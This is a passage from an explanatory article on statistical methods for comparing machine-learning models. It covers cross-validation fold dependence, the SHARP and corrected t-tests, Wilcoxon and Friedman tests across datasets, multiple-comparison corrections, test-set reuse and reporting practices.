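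They found no association between the use of a suitable test and a study's year, scientific field, impact factor, journal policy, or sharing of data and code. Only six studies used a suitable test, so this is weak evidence that these factors make no difference. Still, some studies in journals with strict policies, and some that shared their code, used an unsuitable test.

Zeng and colleagues measured its effect using comparisons in which the null hypothesis was true. They drew a sample from a large dataset and made two copies. In each copy, they shuffled the labels of the same share of cases, chosen separately for each copy. They then trained the same algorithm on both copies, with the same folds, and tested all the models on the original labels. Neither copy had an advantage on average, so every significant difference was a false positive.

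The experiments used data on handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic networks. They covered 420 scenarios, which differed in sample size (from 100 to 2,000), the share of shuffled labels and the tuning method. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test had an average false positive rate of about 19% with one run of ten-fold cross-validation, which rose to 77% with 30 repetitions.

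These rates are close to what the formulas predict. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.1, a nominal 5% t-test would have a false positive rate of about 15% with ten results and 74% with 300. The simulated rates are slightly higher, which suggests that the correlation was often above 0.1.

Entering every case separately, instead of one average per fold, raised the t-test's false positive rate, from 24% to 38% on the metabolic data with a single run. Averaging within each repetition is also a mistake if the researcher then uses the corrected t-test, because these averages are more strongly correlated than the correction allows for.

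### An invalid test and a false finding

Zeng and colleagues stress that they don't claim that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions. Fold dependence affects the standard error but doesn't bias the estimated difference, and a large difference can still be significant in a test that accounts for the dependence. If A had led by 5 points in the ten-fold example, with the same standard deviation, the corrected t would be 4.35 and the p-value about 0.002.

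Readers can often check a published result themselves. For one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the corrected t is the ordinary t divided by 1.45, so a result stays significant at the 5% level if its ordinary t was at least 3.29 (a p-value below about 0.009). A result published with a p-value of 0.03 is no longer significant after the correction, but this only means that the evidence is weaker than the study reported.

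### The SHARP test

Zeng and colleagues also propose a new test, SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), which estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. In each repetition, the researcher

1. splits the data at random into two halves;
2. runs a separate cross-validation of both algorithms within each half;
3. averages the differences in each half, which gives two results.

The two halves have no cases in common, so their results are independent. The squared gap between them averages 2σ², where σ² is now the variance of one half's result. Halves from different repetitions do share cases, so the squared gap between their results averages only 2σ²(1 − *ρ*). Comparing the two kinds of gap makes it possible to estimate both σ² and *ρ*. After *J* repetitions, the overall average has variance

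σ²[1/(2*J*) + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*].

If σ is 0.02 and *ρ* is 0.4, the standard error is 0.0141 with one repetition and 0.0127 with 60, and it cannot fall below 0.0126 however many repetitions are run. To compute the p-value, SHARP estimates σ² and *ρ* assuming that the true difference is zero, divides the average by the resulting standard error, and compares the ratio with a normal distribution.

In the 420 scenarios, SHARP kept its false positive rate near or below 5%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. With five folds, its power averaged 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test. The corrected t-test had nearly as much power as SHARP, but when Zeng and colleagues used it with repeated cross-validation, its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten.

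SHARP's advantage over the corrected t-test depends on how the simulation creates the null hypothesis. When Zeng and colleagues tried a second design, the corrected test also controlled false positives and had about the same power as five-fold SHARP. All the evidence for SHARP comes from its inventors' simulations.

SHARP's main drawback is that it halves the data before cross-validation begins, so with five folds each model trains on only 40% of the cases. SHARP doesn't contradict Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem, because it estimates the variance of this smaller experiment and not of cross-validation on the full data. But a neural network might do worse than a simple linear model with 400 training cases and better with 900, so SHARP could favour the wrong algorithm for a researcher who has 1,000 cases.

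Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default and the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples. SHARP is most suitable when there is enough data that halving it would hardly change the comparison. Otherwise, the corrected t-test on ordinary cross-validation is more practical, as long as the researcher treats a p-value just below 0.05 with caution.

### When an ordinary standard error is valid

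Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. They proved that in large samples, a researcher can pool all *n* held-out losses and calculate a valid 95% confidence interval in the same way as for a separate test set. The same method works for the difference between two algorithms' losses. This case-by-case calculation gave many false positives in Zeng and colleagues' simulations.

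The two results are compatible because they are about different quantities. Bayle and colleagues' interval is for the average error of the *K* models that the researcher trained. Zeng and colleagues test whether two procedures would perform equally well on average over new datasets. In their simulations, the shuffled labels in one copy nearly always do slightly more harm than those in the other, so one set of trained models is slightly worse. A test result that detects this difference is correct as a claim about those models but would be a false positive as a claim about the procedures.

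The proof requires the algorithm to be stable, meaning that replacing one training case has very little effect on its losses. Bayle and colleagues subtract the model's average loss from its loss on a new case, and measure how much the difference changes when one training case is replaced. The mean squared change has to shrink faster than σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a case's expected loss over training sets. A training case can make the model uniformly worse without violating this condition, because the average loss, which the interval is meant to contain, is subtracted. Even the one-nearest-neighbour model can be stable enough, despite having no training error.

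The method was tested on particle-physics and flight-delay data, with between 700 and 11,000 cases. Its confidence intervals had close to 95% coverage and were narrower than those from the other methods. Its tests for comparing algorithms had false positive rates below 5% and the most power. The check on false positives was lenient, because in the examples shown, the tests were for an advantage of the algorithm that was usually worse.

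Every test except the one using a single held-out set had a false positive rate above 5% when the neural network was less regularized (freer to fit its training data closely) and the decision trees were deeper. Confidence intervals for a single algorithm's error were still accurate. The instability of these models matters more in a comparison, because paired differences vary much less than a single model's losses.

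### What cross-validation estimates

A company that plans to use the final model, trained on all the data, needs to know that particular model's true error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that cross-validation gives little information about this error in ordinary linear regression. If the true relationship is linear and the noise is normal with equal variance, then for given inputs the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error.

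The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals of the full regression, because adding any weighted sum of the inputs to the outcomes changes the fitted weights by the same amount in every fold and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. The final model's true error depends only on its fitted weights, which in this setting are independent of the residuals. Cross-validation on a dataset with the same inputs but newly drawn outcomes would therefore estimate that model's error just as well.

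Cross-validation is thus better at estimating the average error over many training sets than the error of the final model. Bates and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with logistic regression, though there the estimate was weakly correlated with the final model's error. The distinction matters little when there are many cases and few inputs, because then every training set produces nearly the same model.

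The usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be much too narrow when data are scarce. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which were relevant, the usual 90% intervals missed the final model's true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. With 20 inputs and ordinary linear regression, coverage was poor until there were about 400 cases.

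Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures how wrong cross-validation tends to be. The researcher holds out one fold, cross-validates on the rest to get an estimated error, then trains a model on the rest and measures its error on the held-out fold. The squared difference between the two errors reflects both the inaccuracy of cross-validation and chance variation in the held-out fold. The researcher estimates the chance variation from the spread of the losses in that fold, subtracts it, and averages over many random splits.

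In a fuller set of simulations with 90 cases, this method reduced the share of 90% intervals that missed from 28% to 13%, but made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. With ten folds and 200 random splits, it takes 20,000 training runs if the researcher follows the published algorithm literally. Holding out a single fifth of the data takes one run, but it produced intervals more than twice as wide as the usual ones.

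The right standard error therefore depends on the claim:

| What the claim is about | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The models trained during this cross-validation | The ordinary standard error of all the losses, if the algorithm is stable and there are many cases |
| The final model trained on all the data | Nested cross-validation, or a new test set |
| The algorithm's average over new training sets | The corrected t-test or SHARP for comparing two algorithms, with their assumptions stated |

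### The limits of testing an algorithm without assumptions

The corrected t-test assumes a value for the correlation, and SHARP assumes that its results are roughly normal with a common correlation between repetitions. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, asked whether any test could avoid such assumptions. They considered all "black-box" tests, such as cross-validation. These tests can run the algorithm any finite number of times, on real or simulated data, but can't use knowledge of how it works.

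It has been proved that no valid black-box test can have much power to show that an algorithm's average error is below a given limit, unless the researcher has many times more cases than one training set contains. Testing a particular trained model is easier, because it needs only enough held-out cases.

Repeating cross-validation on the same data can miss a rare problem that raises an algorithm's average error. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is corrupted in a way that ruins training, so a model has an error rate of 50% if its training set contains such a case and 10% otherwise. About 9.5% of training sets of 1,000 cases contain at least one corrupted case, so the algorithm's average error is 13.8%. A researcher with 1,111 cases, enough for ten-fold cross-validation with training sets of 1,000, has an 89% chance of having no corrupted cases. Every model will then have an error rate of about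 10%, however often the researcher reshuffles the data.

Stability is enough for the intervals from Bayle and colleagues, but Luo and Barber showed that it doesn't remove the limit for an algorithm's average error unless the algorithm is so stable that every training set gives essentially the same model. They found similar limits for comparing two algorithms.

With enough data, a researcher can avoid fold dependence by testing a claim about smaller training sets. For example, a researcher with 10,000 cases can split them into ten separate blocks of 1,000, then train both algorithms on 900 cases from each block and test them on the other 100. The ten differences in performance come from separate data, so the ordinary paired t-test needs only the usual assumption that they are roughly normal. The result applies to training sets of 900. For a claim about training sets of 9,000, the same data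 would provide only one independent comparison.

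## Testing across several datasets, many models and reused test sets

A result on one dataset can't show that a method will do well on other kinds of problem. A test of that claim treats each dataset as one observation, so ten datasets give a sample of ten, however many cases each contains.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out a procedure for comparing classifiers across several datasets. Dependence between cross-validation folds, which undermines many tests within one dataset, does little harm here. Cross-validation only has to produce one reliable score per method on each dataset, and the test then measures how much the score differences vary between datasets, which are separate from each other.

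### Two methods on several datasets

For two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher

1. subtracts one method's score from the other's on each dataset;
2. ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest has rank 1;
3. adds up the ranks of the positive differences, and separately those of the negative ones;
4. compares the smaller total with a table of critical values.

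Demšar tried this on C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, comparing its scores with and without tuning one setting. On 14 datasets, tuning raised the score on ten, lowered it on two and made no difference on two. The ranks add up to 93 for the gains and 12 for the losses, with the ranks of the ties split equally between the two totals. A difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller total is 21 or less, so this improvement is significant, with a p-value of about 0.01.

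The test assumes that if neither method is better, the differences are symmetric around zero, so each rank is equally likely to belong to a gain or a loss. With five datasets, winning on all five gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, the same as in McNemar's test when there are five disagreements and all favour one method. Significance at the 5% level therefore needs at least six datasets, and winning on all six gives a p-value of 0.031.

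The simpler sign test only counts wins, and has the same minimum p-value. In Demšar's list of critical values, five wins out of five is significant in a two-sided test, but the cut-offs match a one-sided test. Under the same cut-offs, 11 wins out of 14 is also significant, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057.

A paired t-test on the C4.5 differences gives a p-value of about 0.014, so the choice of test hardly matters in this example. It matters more when one dataset has a huge difference, which can dominate the average used in the t-test but gets no more than the top rank in the Wilcoxon test. In simulated studies that each drew ten datasets from a collection of 40, the Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values than the t-test in almost all cases. This suggests that the Wilcoxon test has more power, but the simulations couldn't measure false positives because nobody knew which algorithms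 were truly equal.

Some researchers count only the datasets on which a difference is significant, but Demšar objects that this throws away evidence. If method A beats method B on all 1,000 datasets tested, but never significantly, luck is not a plausible explanation.

### Ranking more than two methods

With more methods, the researcher ranks all of them on each dataset, giving 1 to the best, and averages each method's ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For *k* methods on *N* datasets, with average ranks *Rⱼ*, the statistic is

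χ² = [12*N*/(*k*(*k* + 1))] × [Σ*Rⱼ*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4],

which roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom if all the methods are equally good. Demšar compared four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. Their average ranks were 3.14 with default settings, 2.00 with the first setting tuned, 2.89 with a second setting tuned, and 1.96 with both tuned. The statistic is 9.28, with a p-value of about 0.03.

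A significant Friedman test only shows that some of the methods differ. To find out which, researchers often use the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their average ranks are at least

*q*√[*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)]

apart, where *q* grows with the number of methods to allow for all the pairs. This distance is the critical difference. For five methods, *q* is 2.728 at the 5% level, so on 30 datasets the average ranks have to be 1.11 apart. For the four versions of C4.5 the critical difference is 1.25, and the best and worst are only 1.18 apart. The Friedman test is significant, but the Nemenyi test can't identify a single pair that differs.

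### When other methods change the result

A method's rank depends on which other methods are in the experiment. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that this can change the result of a mean-ranks test between two methods whose own scores haven't changed.

Suppose that methods A and B each win on half of 30 datasets, by similar amounts. A researcher then adds four weaker variants of A, which all beat B where A does and lose to B elsewhere. A now ranks first and B sixth on half of the datasets, while B ranks first and A second on the other half. A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 3.5. The critical difference for six methods is 1.38, so A appears significantly better, even though the two are evenly matched. A researcher could easily do this by accident, since papers often include simplified versions of the new method.

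Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two methods. If all orderings of *k* methods are equally likely, the gap between two methods' ranks on one dataset has a variance of *k*(*k* + 1)/6, which is 1 for two methods and 5 for five. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 datasets, a sign test detected method B's advantage over method A 94% of the time. When they added three much better methods, the test based on average ranks detected it only about 5% of the time, because the new methods left the rank gap between A and B unchanged but more than doubled the critical difference.

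Whether two real classifiers differ significantly can also depend on which other classifiers are tested with them. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate version called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets. They tested the two alongside each possible pair from five other classifiers, and the difference between them was significant in seven of the ten groups. A Wilcoxon test uses only the two classifiers' own results, so its p-value is 0.0002 whichever others are in the group. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend comparing pairs directly, with the Wilcoxon or sign test, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

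### Correcting for many comparisons

If a researcher tests *m* independent comparisons at the 5% level and the null hypothesis is true in every one, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 64% for 20 comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 tests would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive at or below 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. As Williams notes, the tests don't need to be independent.

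Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and more power. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. Demšar applied it to the three tuned versions of C4.5, comparing each with the default:

| Version | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both settings tuned | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
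| First setting tuned | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Second setting tuned | 0.607 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm. Holm's cut-offs are looser but still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. Suppose that two of the three null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches one of them, both are still untested, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/2. The chance that either has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

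Making fewer comparisons also helps. Comparing one new method with each of four rivals takes four comparisons, whereas testing every pair takes ten. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful corrections for researchers who need to test every pair. The count has to include every comparison the researcher made, including any left out of the paper.

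### A 2026 benchmark with 108 datasets

*STRABLE* (2026) compares methods for making predictions from tables that contain both text and numbers. It covers 108 tables and 445 pipelines, most of which combine a way of turning text into numbers with a learning algorithm. It presents its main results in a critical difference diagram, a format Demšar introduced. The diagram places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that don't differ significantly.

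After a Friedman test, *STRABLE* uses the Conover–Iman test instead of Nemenyi's. The Conover–Iman test estimates the variance from the observed ranks instead of assuming that all orderings are equally likely. The benchmark's description gives a 5% cut-off for each pair and no correction for the number of pairs. A significant Friedman test doesn't replace such a correction. If 30 pipelines are equally good and a few others are clearly worse, the worse ones will make the Friedman test significant, and the 435 pairs among the 30 equal ones will then produce about 22 false positives on average. Small separations in the diagram are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

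The top two pipelines had average ranks of 9.3 and 9.6. Both use the same learning algorithm, but one encodes text with an 8-billion-parameter language model and the other just counts character sequences. The gap in rank is so small that most users would reasonably choose the character counts, which need less computation.

The ranks' dependence on the other methods was not a serious problem in this case. When *STRABLE* removed one pipeline and recalculated the ranks, only two pipelines changed places, and they had been almost tied.

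### Datasets are not a random sample

All of these tests treat the datasets as independent draws from a population of problems. In practice, researchers use the datasets that are available and that reviewers expect.

*STRABLE* ranks pipelines by their performance on 108 tables. When its researchers split the tables into random halves, the rankings from the two halves differed on the order of only 7% of the pairs of pipelines. They estimate that the full ranking would differ on about 3.5% of pairs from a ranking based on unlimited tables of the same kind. But the ranking from the third of the tables with the most words per cell was almost unrelated to the ranking from the third with the fewest (a correlation of about 0.09, where 1 means the same order). Only five of the 108 tables consist mainly of free text. The overall ranking is therefore a good guide for tables that resemble the typical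 table in the benchmark, but a poor one for tables of long product reviews.

The choice of tasks matters even more when there are few of them. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first. In GLUE, an older benchmark, seven of the nine tasks involve comparing two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours models with a built-in mechanism for such comparisons.

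No significance test can correct for an unrepresentative choice of datasets. The p-value from a Wilcoxon test applies to a hypothetical population of datasets that the chosen ones fairly represent, so a paper should describe how its authors chose the datasets and report the score on each one.

### Practical equivalence

A Wilcoxon test on many datasets can detect a difference too small to matter, and it can't show that two methods are equally good. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, propose a Bayesian version that addresses both problems. The researcher first chooses a region of practical equivalence, such as differences in accuracy of less than 1 percentage point. A computer then

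1. gives each dataset a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1;
2. averages the differences for every pair of datasets, and adds up the weights of the pairs that favour A by more than 1 point, favour B by more than 1 point, or do neither;
3. records which of these three outcomes has the largest total;
4. repeats this 150,000 times with new weights.

The probability of an outcome is the share of repeats in which it comes first. The random weights represent uncertainty about how common each kind of dataset is. The calculation also includes an imaginary dataset with no difference, which acts as a weak prior. Moving its difference to either extreme changed the probabilities by only a few percentage points.

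Benavoli and colleagues applied the method to classifiers on 54 datasets. These included AODE, another elaboration of naive Bayes, and J48, a decision-tree program:

| First and second method | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| J48 and grafted J48 | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes and AODE | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
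| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Hidden naive Bayes and J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |

Grafted J48 is a slight modification of J48. The Wilcoxon test finds a highly significant difference between them, but the Bayesian test gives a probability of almost 1 that the difference is too small to matter. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test is inconclusive, while the Bayesian test gives positive evidence that the two are equivalent.

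In the last row, the evidence is the same under both tests, but their thresholds aren't equally strict. Halving the two-sided p-value of 0.067 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.033, and one minus that is 0.967, almost the same as the Bayesian test's 0.966. The Bayesian result is above the usual threshold of 0.95 while 0.067 isn't significant, but that doesn't mean the Bayesian test is more sensitive.

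The probabilities are also easy to misread. The 0.897 for AODE is the probability that an advantage of more than 1 point is the most common of the three outcomes. It doesn't mean that AODE is better by more than 1 point on 90% of datasets.

The width of the region is a judgement. Williams points out that 1 percentage point is a fifth of the errors for a classifier with 95% accuracy, but matters much less at 75%. A researcher who chooses the width after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer. Williams also cites an argument that Bayesian analysis makes corrections for multiple comparisons less necessary. The argument is more convincing for a model that analyses all the methods together and pulls extreme estimates towards the average than for separate analyses of each pair. A researcher who runs 20 separate analyses and reports the most favourable one will still exaggerate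 the result.

Confidence curves avoid both a fixed threshold and a prior. Berrar (2017), in *Confidence Curves*, proposes them as an alternative to significance tests for comparing classifiers. The curve shows, for every possible true difference, the p-value from testing whether the true difference has that value. For classifiers A and B on the 1,000 held-out cases, where A's 2-point lead has a standard error of 1 point, the curve peaks at 2 points, where the p-value is 1. It falls to 0.32 at 1 and 3 points, and to 0.045 at 0 and 4 points. The data are therefore as compatible with a 4-point lead as with no lead, which a reader who saw only "p = 0.045" might not realize. The curve also shows the confidence interval at every level, such as the 50% interval, which runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 points.

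### Reusing one test set

The confidence interval for a fixed model assumes that nobody used the test set to build or choose the model. Researchers break this assumption when they try many models on one test set and keep the ones that perform well on it.

The mildest form of test-set reuse is choosing the best of several models that were all ready before anyone saw a test score. Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no cases and every model guesses at random. Each model's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but the best of 100 models will typically score about 54%, and the best of 1,000 about 55%. A Bonferroni correction can account for this selection because the researcher knows how many models were compared.

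Reusing a test set is more dangerous when people can see their scores and act on them. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses, sees each score, and reverses all the answers in any set that scores below 50%. The sets now average about 51.3% on this test. A majority vote of the 100 sets on each case combines these small advantages and scores about 60%. With 1,000 sets, the vote scores about 79%, though its accuracy on new cases is still 50%.

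In 2015, Blum and Hardt described an attack that raises a test score by an amount roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test cases. In the same year, Dwork and colleagues developed a theory of how far a test score can drift from the true performance when each new model depends on earlier scores. According to Dehghani and colleagues, the theory implies that test results may no longer indicate quality once there are many more models than test cases. Information about the test set can leak even without cheating, because researchers publish the best of the models they tried and others copy the settings.

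These are worst cases, because real researchers don't submit random guesses. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured overfitting in practice, using 120 competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the private part decides the winner, and its scores stay hidden until the end. If contestants overfit the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

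Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within 2 points and about equally likely to go in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but one hadn't split its data at random, and the other four had either very small test sets or thousands of recordings from only seven people. They also checked the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting is most likely. Among the four competitions with the most submissions, this group's public scores were noticeably too high in only one, by about 1 point.

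Many of the gaps were still larger than chance would explain. One competition had nearly 200,000 test cases, enough to make even a tiny gap statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting from reusing the test set.

This is good evidence that ordinary reuse rarely ruins a large test set, but an error of up to a point still matters when two models are half a point apart. Kaggle's contestants also knew that hidden data would decide the winner, so they had a reason not to tune their models to the public score. Researchers working on a published benchmark usually don't have their models checked on hidden data.

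The Kaggle study also doesn't cover models that have seen the test answers in training. This is a particular concern for models trained on large web collections, because even their first score on a public test may be too high. One model in *STRABLE* was trained on millions of tables from the web and GitHub, and a search found possible overlap with the benchmark. Removing that model barely changed the order of the others, but this can't show whether its own score was too high. The model came first on tables mainly of structured codes, and *STRABLE* names contamination as a possible reason.

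## Judging a paper that reports only a score

Many papers report none of the numbers these tests need. Of 121 sampled papers from NeurIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference, 32% gave confidence intervals and only 3% made a formal statistical comparison. A paper without either can still be right, but its readers have to work out for themselves how much the score could have varied by chance and whether that matters for the paper's claim.

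### How common the practice is

Newer counts from other parts of the field are no more encouraging. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The figure is approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately across the review's questions. The two samples also contain different kinds of paper, so the figure doesn't show that reporting has got worse since 2017.

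*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 medical imaging papers from a 2023 conference. It found significance tests in 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour in an image). More than half of the studies that Zeng and colleagues found in biomedical journals also had no clear test or interval.

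Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, calls hypothesis testing "extremely rare" in work on new deep-learning methods. Trosten read ten highly cited papers from a leading computer-vision conference, and none reported any measure of uncertainty. But Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, describes significance testing as widely used in machine learning.

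Berrar and Trosten describe different parts of the field. Berrar writes about comparing classifiers on many benchmark datasets or in cross-validation, where training is often quick and researchers have followed procedures like Demšar's for years. Drummond, in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, was already complaining in 2006 that papers of this kind often needed a statistical test to be accepted. Trosten writes about large neural networks, which researchers often train only once. Neither has strong evidence about how common testing is overall. Trosten's survey covered ten papers, all read by one person, and Berrar relies on reviewer guidelines and earlier articles, not a count.

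### Judging models by their predictions

Some researchers report only a score because they have chosen to judge models by predictive accuracy. Breiman (2001) described two cultures in *Statistical Modeling*. Members of the first assume that a particular random process produced the data, such as a linear regression with normal errors, and check that assumption with goodness-of-fit tests and residuals. Members of the second treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on held-out data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture.

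As a consultant, Breiman worked on a project to tell from a chemical measurement whether a compound contained chlorine. His team trained a decision tree on 25,000 compounds and tested it on another 5,000, where it was 95% accurate. A 95% confidence interval would have run from about 94.4% to 95.6%, which would hardly have changed anyone's decision. Another project, to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, failed because the final model gave too many false alarms. A significance test would not have helped, because a model can be clearly better than chance and still give too many false alarms to be useful.

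Breiman mainly objected to conclusions that depend on an assumed model. In a simulated regression with seven inputs, standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. So a researcher could pass every check, report a coefficient as significant at the 5% level, and still describe a mechanism that didn't exist.

This justifies not using the F-test on a random forest, but it doesn't justify leaving out a confidence interval for held-out accuracy. The interval requires independent cases from the right population but no assumption about how the inputs produce the outcomes, so it is still appropriate now that Breiman's culture has largely won. Recht (2026), in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, reports that students in a graduate seminar now take it for granted that a neural network is the better choice for the prediction problems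 on Breiman's list.

### Ranking by score

The practice of ranking models by one number also has a history in research funding. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA had spent years funding AI researchers who promised quick solutions to translation and object recognition but did not deliver them. In the late 1980s it adopted the common task framework, in which every team worked on the same prediction problem with the same public training data, and DARPA evaluated the results on data the teams had not seen. On a DARPA speech benchmark from 1987, the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

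Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about this change. Older researchers remembered a small community where everyone knew each other and judged systems by watching demonstrations. That could not last as the field grew from 715 authors at its main venues in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. One researcher recalled that DARPA's attitude under the director who took over in 2001 was "show me the metrics".

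A bare score is enough for some of these purposes. In a contest with fixed rules, such as the Netflix Prize, everyone agrees in advance that the best score wins, so nobody needs to show that the winner would win again. A funder tracking progress in speech recognition can also tolerate some luck in each year's result. If the best error rate falls from 25% to 5% over several years, it doesn't matter that any one year's figure could be off by half a point.

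According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark score can be treated as an estimate of future error if the test data are independent of the models, the cases are drawn independently from the population of interest, and there are enough cases. A paper that reports only a score should at least state how many test cases it used and where they came from, so that readers can check these conditions.

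### Large test sets and expensive training

With 50,000 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval is ±0.35 points. The margin for the difference between two such models is about ±0.5 points if we ignore the pairing, and usually smaller if we account for it. A 3-point lead on a test set this large is therefore enough to support a claim about the two trained models without a significance test.

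A claim about the training methods is less secure. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 points, so two equally good methods would differ by half a point or more about 24% of the time, however large the test set.

Researchers often leave out the variation between seeds because they can't afford to train a large model several times. This is reasonable if they limit their claim to the model they trained. But it doesn't justify leaving out the sampling error of the test set, which they can calculate from the same run with very little computation. They can report a Wilson interval, for example, or the counts for a McNemar test.

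Not knowing which tests are valid is a reasonable excuse for reporting only a score, because a bare score is less misleading than a p-value of 0.001 computed by treating 300 correlated results as independent. Drummond and Japkowicz, in *Warning*, note that researchers often use tests "blindly", and Zeng and colleagues found that nearly all the clearly described tests on cross-validation folds ignored the dependence between folds. Researchers who aren't sure which test to use can publish each model's result on every test case so that anyone can run the right one.

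Publication incentives explain much of why papers report only a score, but they don't justify it. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described the typical paper's immediate goal as another 2% and "the boldface black entry on the table". A confidence interval might show that the boldface entry is statistically tied with the next-best one. Trosten says that a paper whose model beats all its rivals on the standard benchmarks is almost certain to be published, however little else it contributes.

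Conferences can weaken this incentive. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines have separate categories for negative results and for highly novel ideas that a single paper can't fully validate. A researcher with an interesting idea and a small, uncertain gain therefore has a way to publish it without overstating the gain.

### The case against significance tests

Some researchers think the field would be better off with fewer significance tests. Drummond argues that requiring them lets in papers with tiny but "statistically significant" improvements and keeps out papers with new ideas. The null hypothesis of no difference is rarely believable, because two different algorithms almost never have exactly the same accuracy. With enough data, a test will detect even a tiny difference.

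Drummond also doubts that the test cases are a random sample of anything. One popular dataset for finding splice sites, the boundaries between segments of a gene, has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but in real DNA the ratio is more like 1 to 20. If a classifier gets 95% of each class right, 95% of the sites it flags on the benchmark are real. In real DNA, it would flag 0.95 real sites for every 20 × 0.05 = 1 false one, so fewer than half of the sites it flags would be real. A confidence interval computed from the benchmark would not account for this drop.

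Comparisons are often unfair as well. Drummond notes that researchers commonly tune their own algorithm carefully but run the competing one with default settings. The resulting difference may be highly significant but show only that tuning helps.

Drummond and Japkowicz disagreed on some of these points and wrote their paper as a debate. One side wants to keep significance tests but teach them better, because people easily fool themselves about their own algorithms and others then waste time on ideas that don't work. The other side wants more open-ended experiments and objects to compulsory tests because they replace personal judgement with a procedure that few people understand.

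Berrar's objection concerns replication. Suppose a comparison gives a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true gap equals the observed one. If someone repeats the experiment on new data, the new gap is equally likely to be larger or smaller, so the chance of another significant result is about 50%. With a p-value of 0.01, the observed gap is 2.58 standard errors, and a repeat would exceed the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors about 73% of the time. Berrar estimates about 75% for that case.

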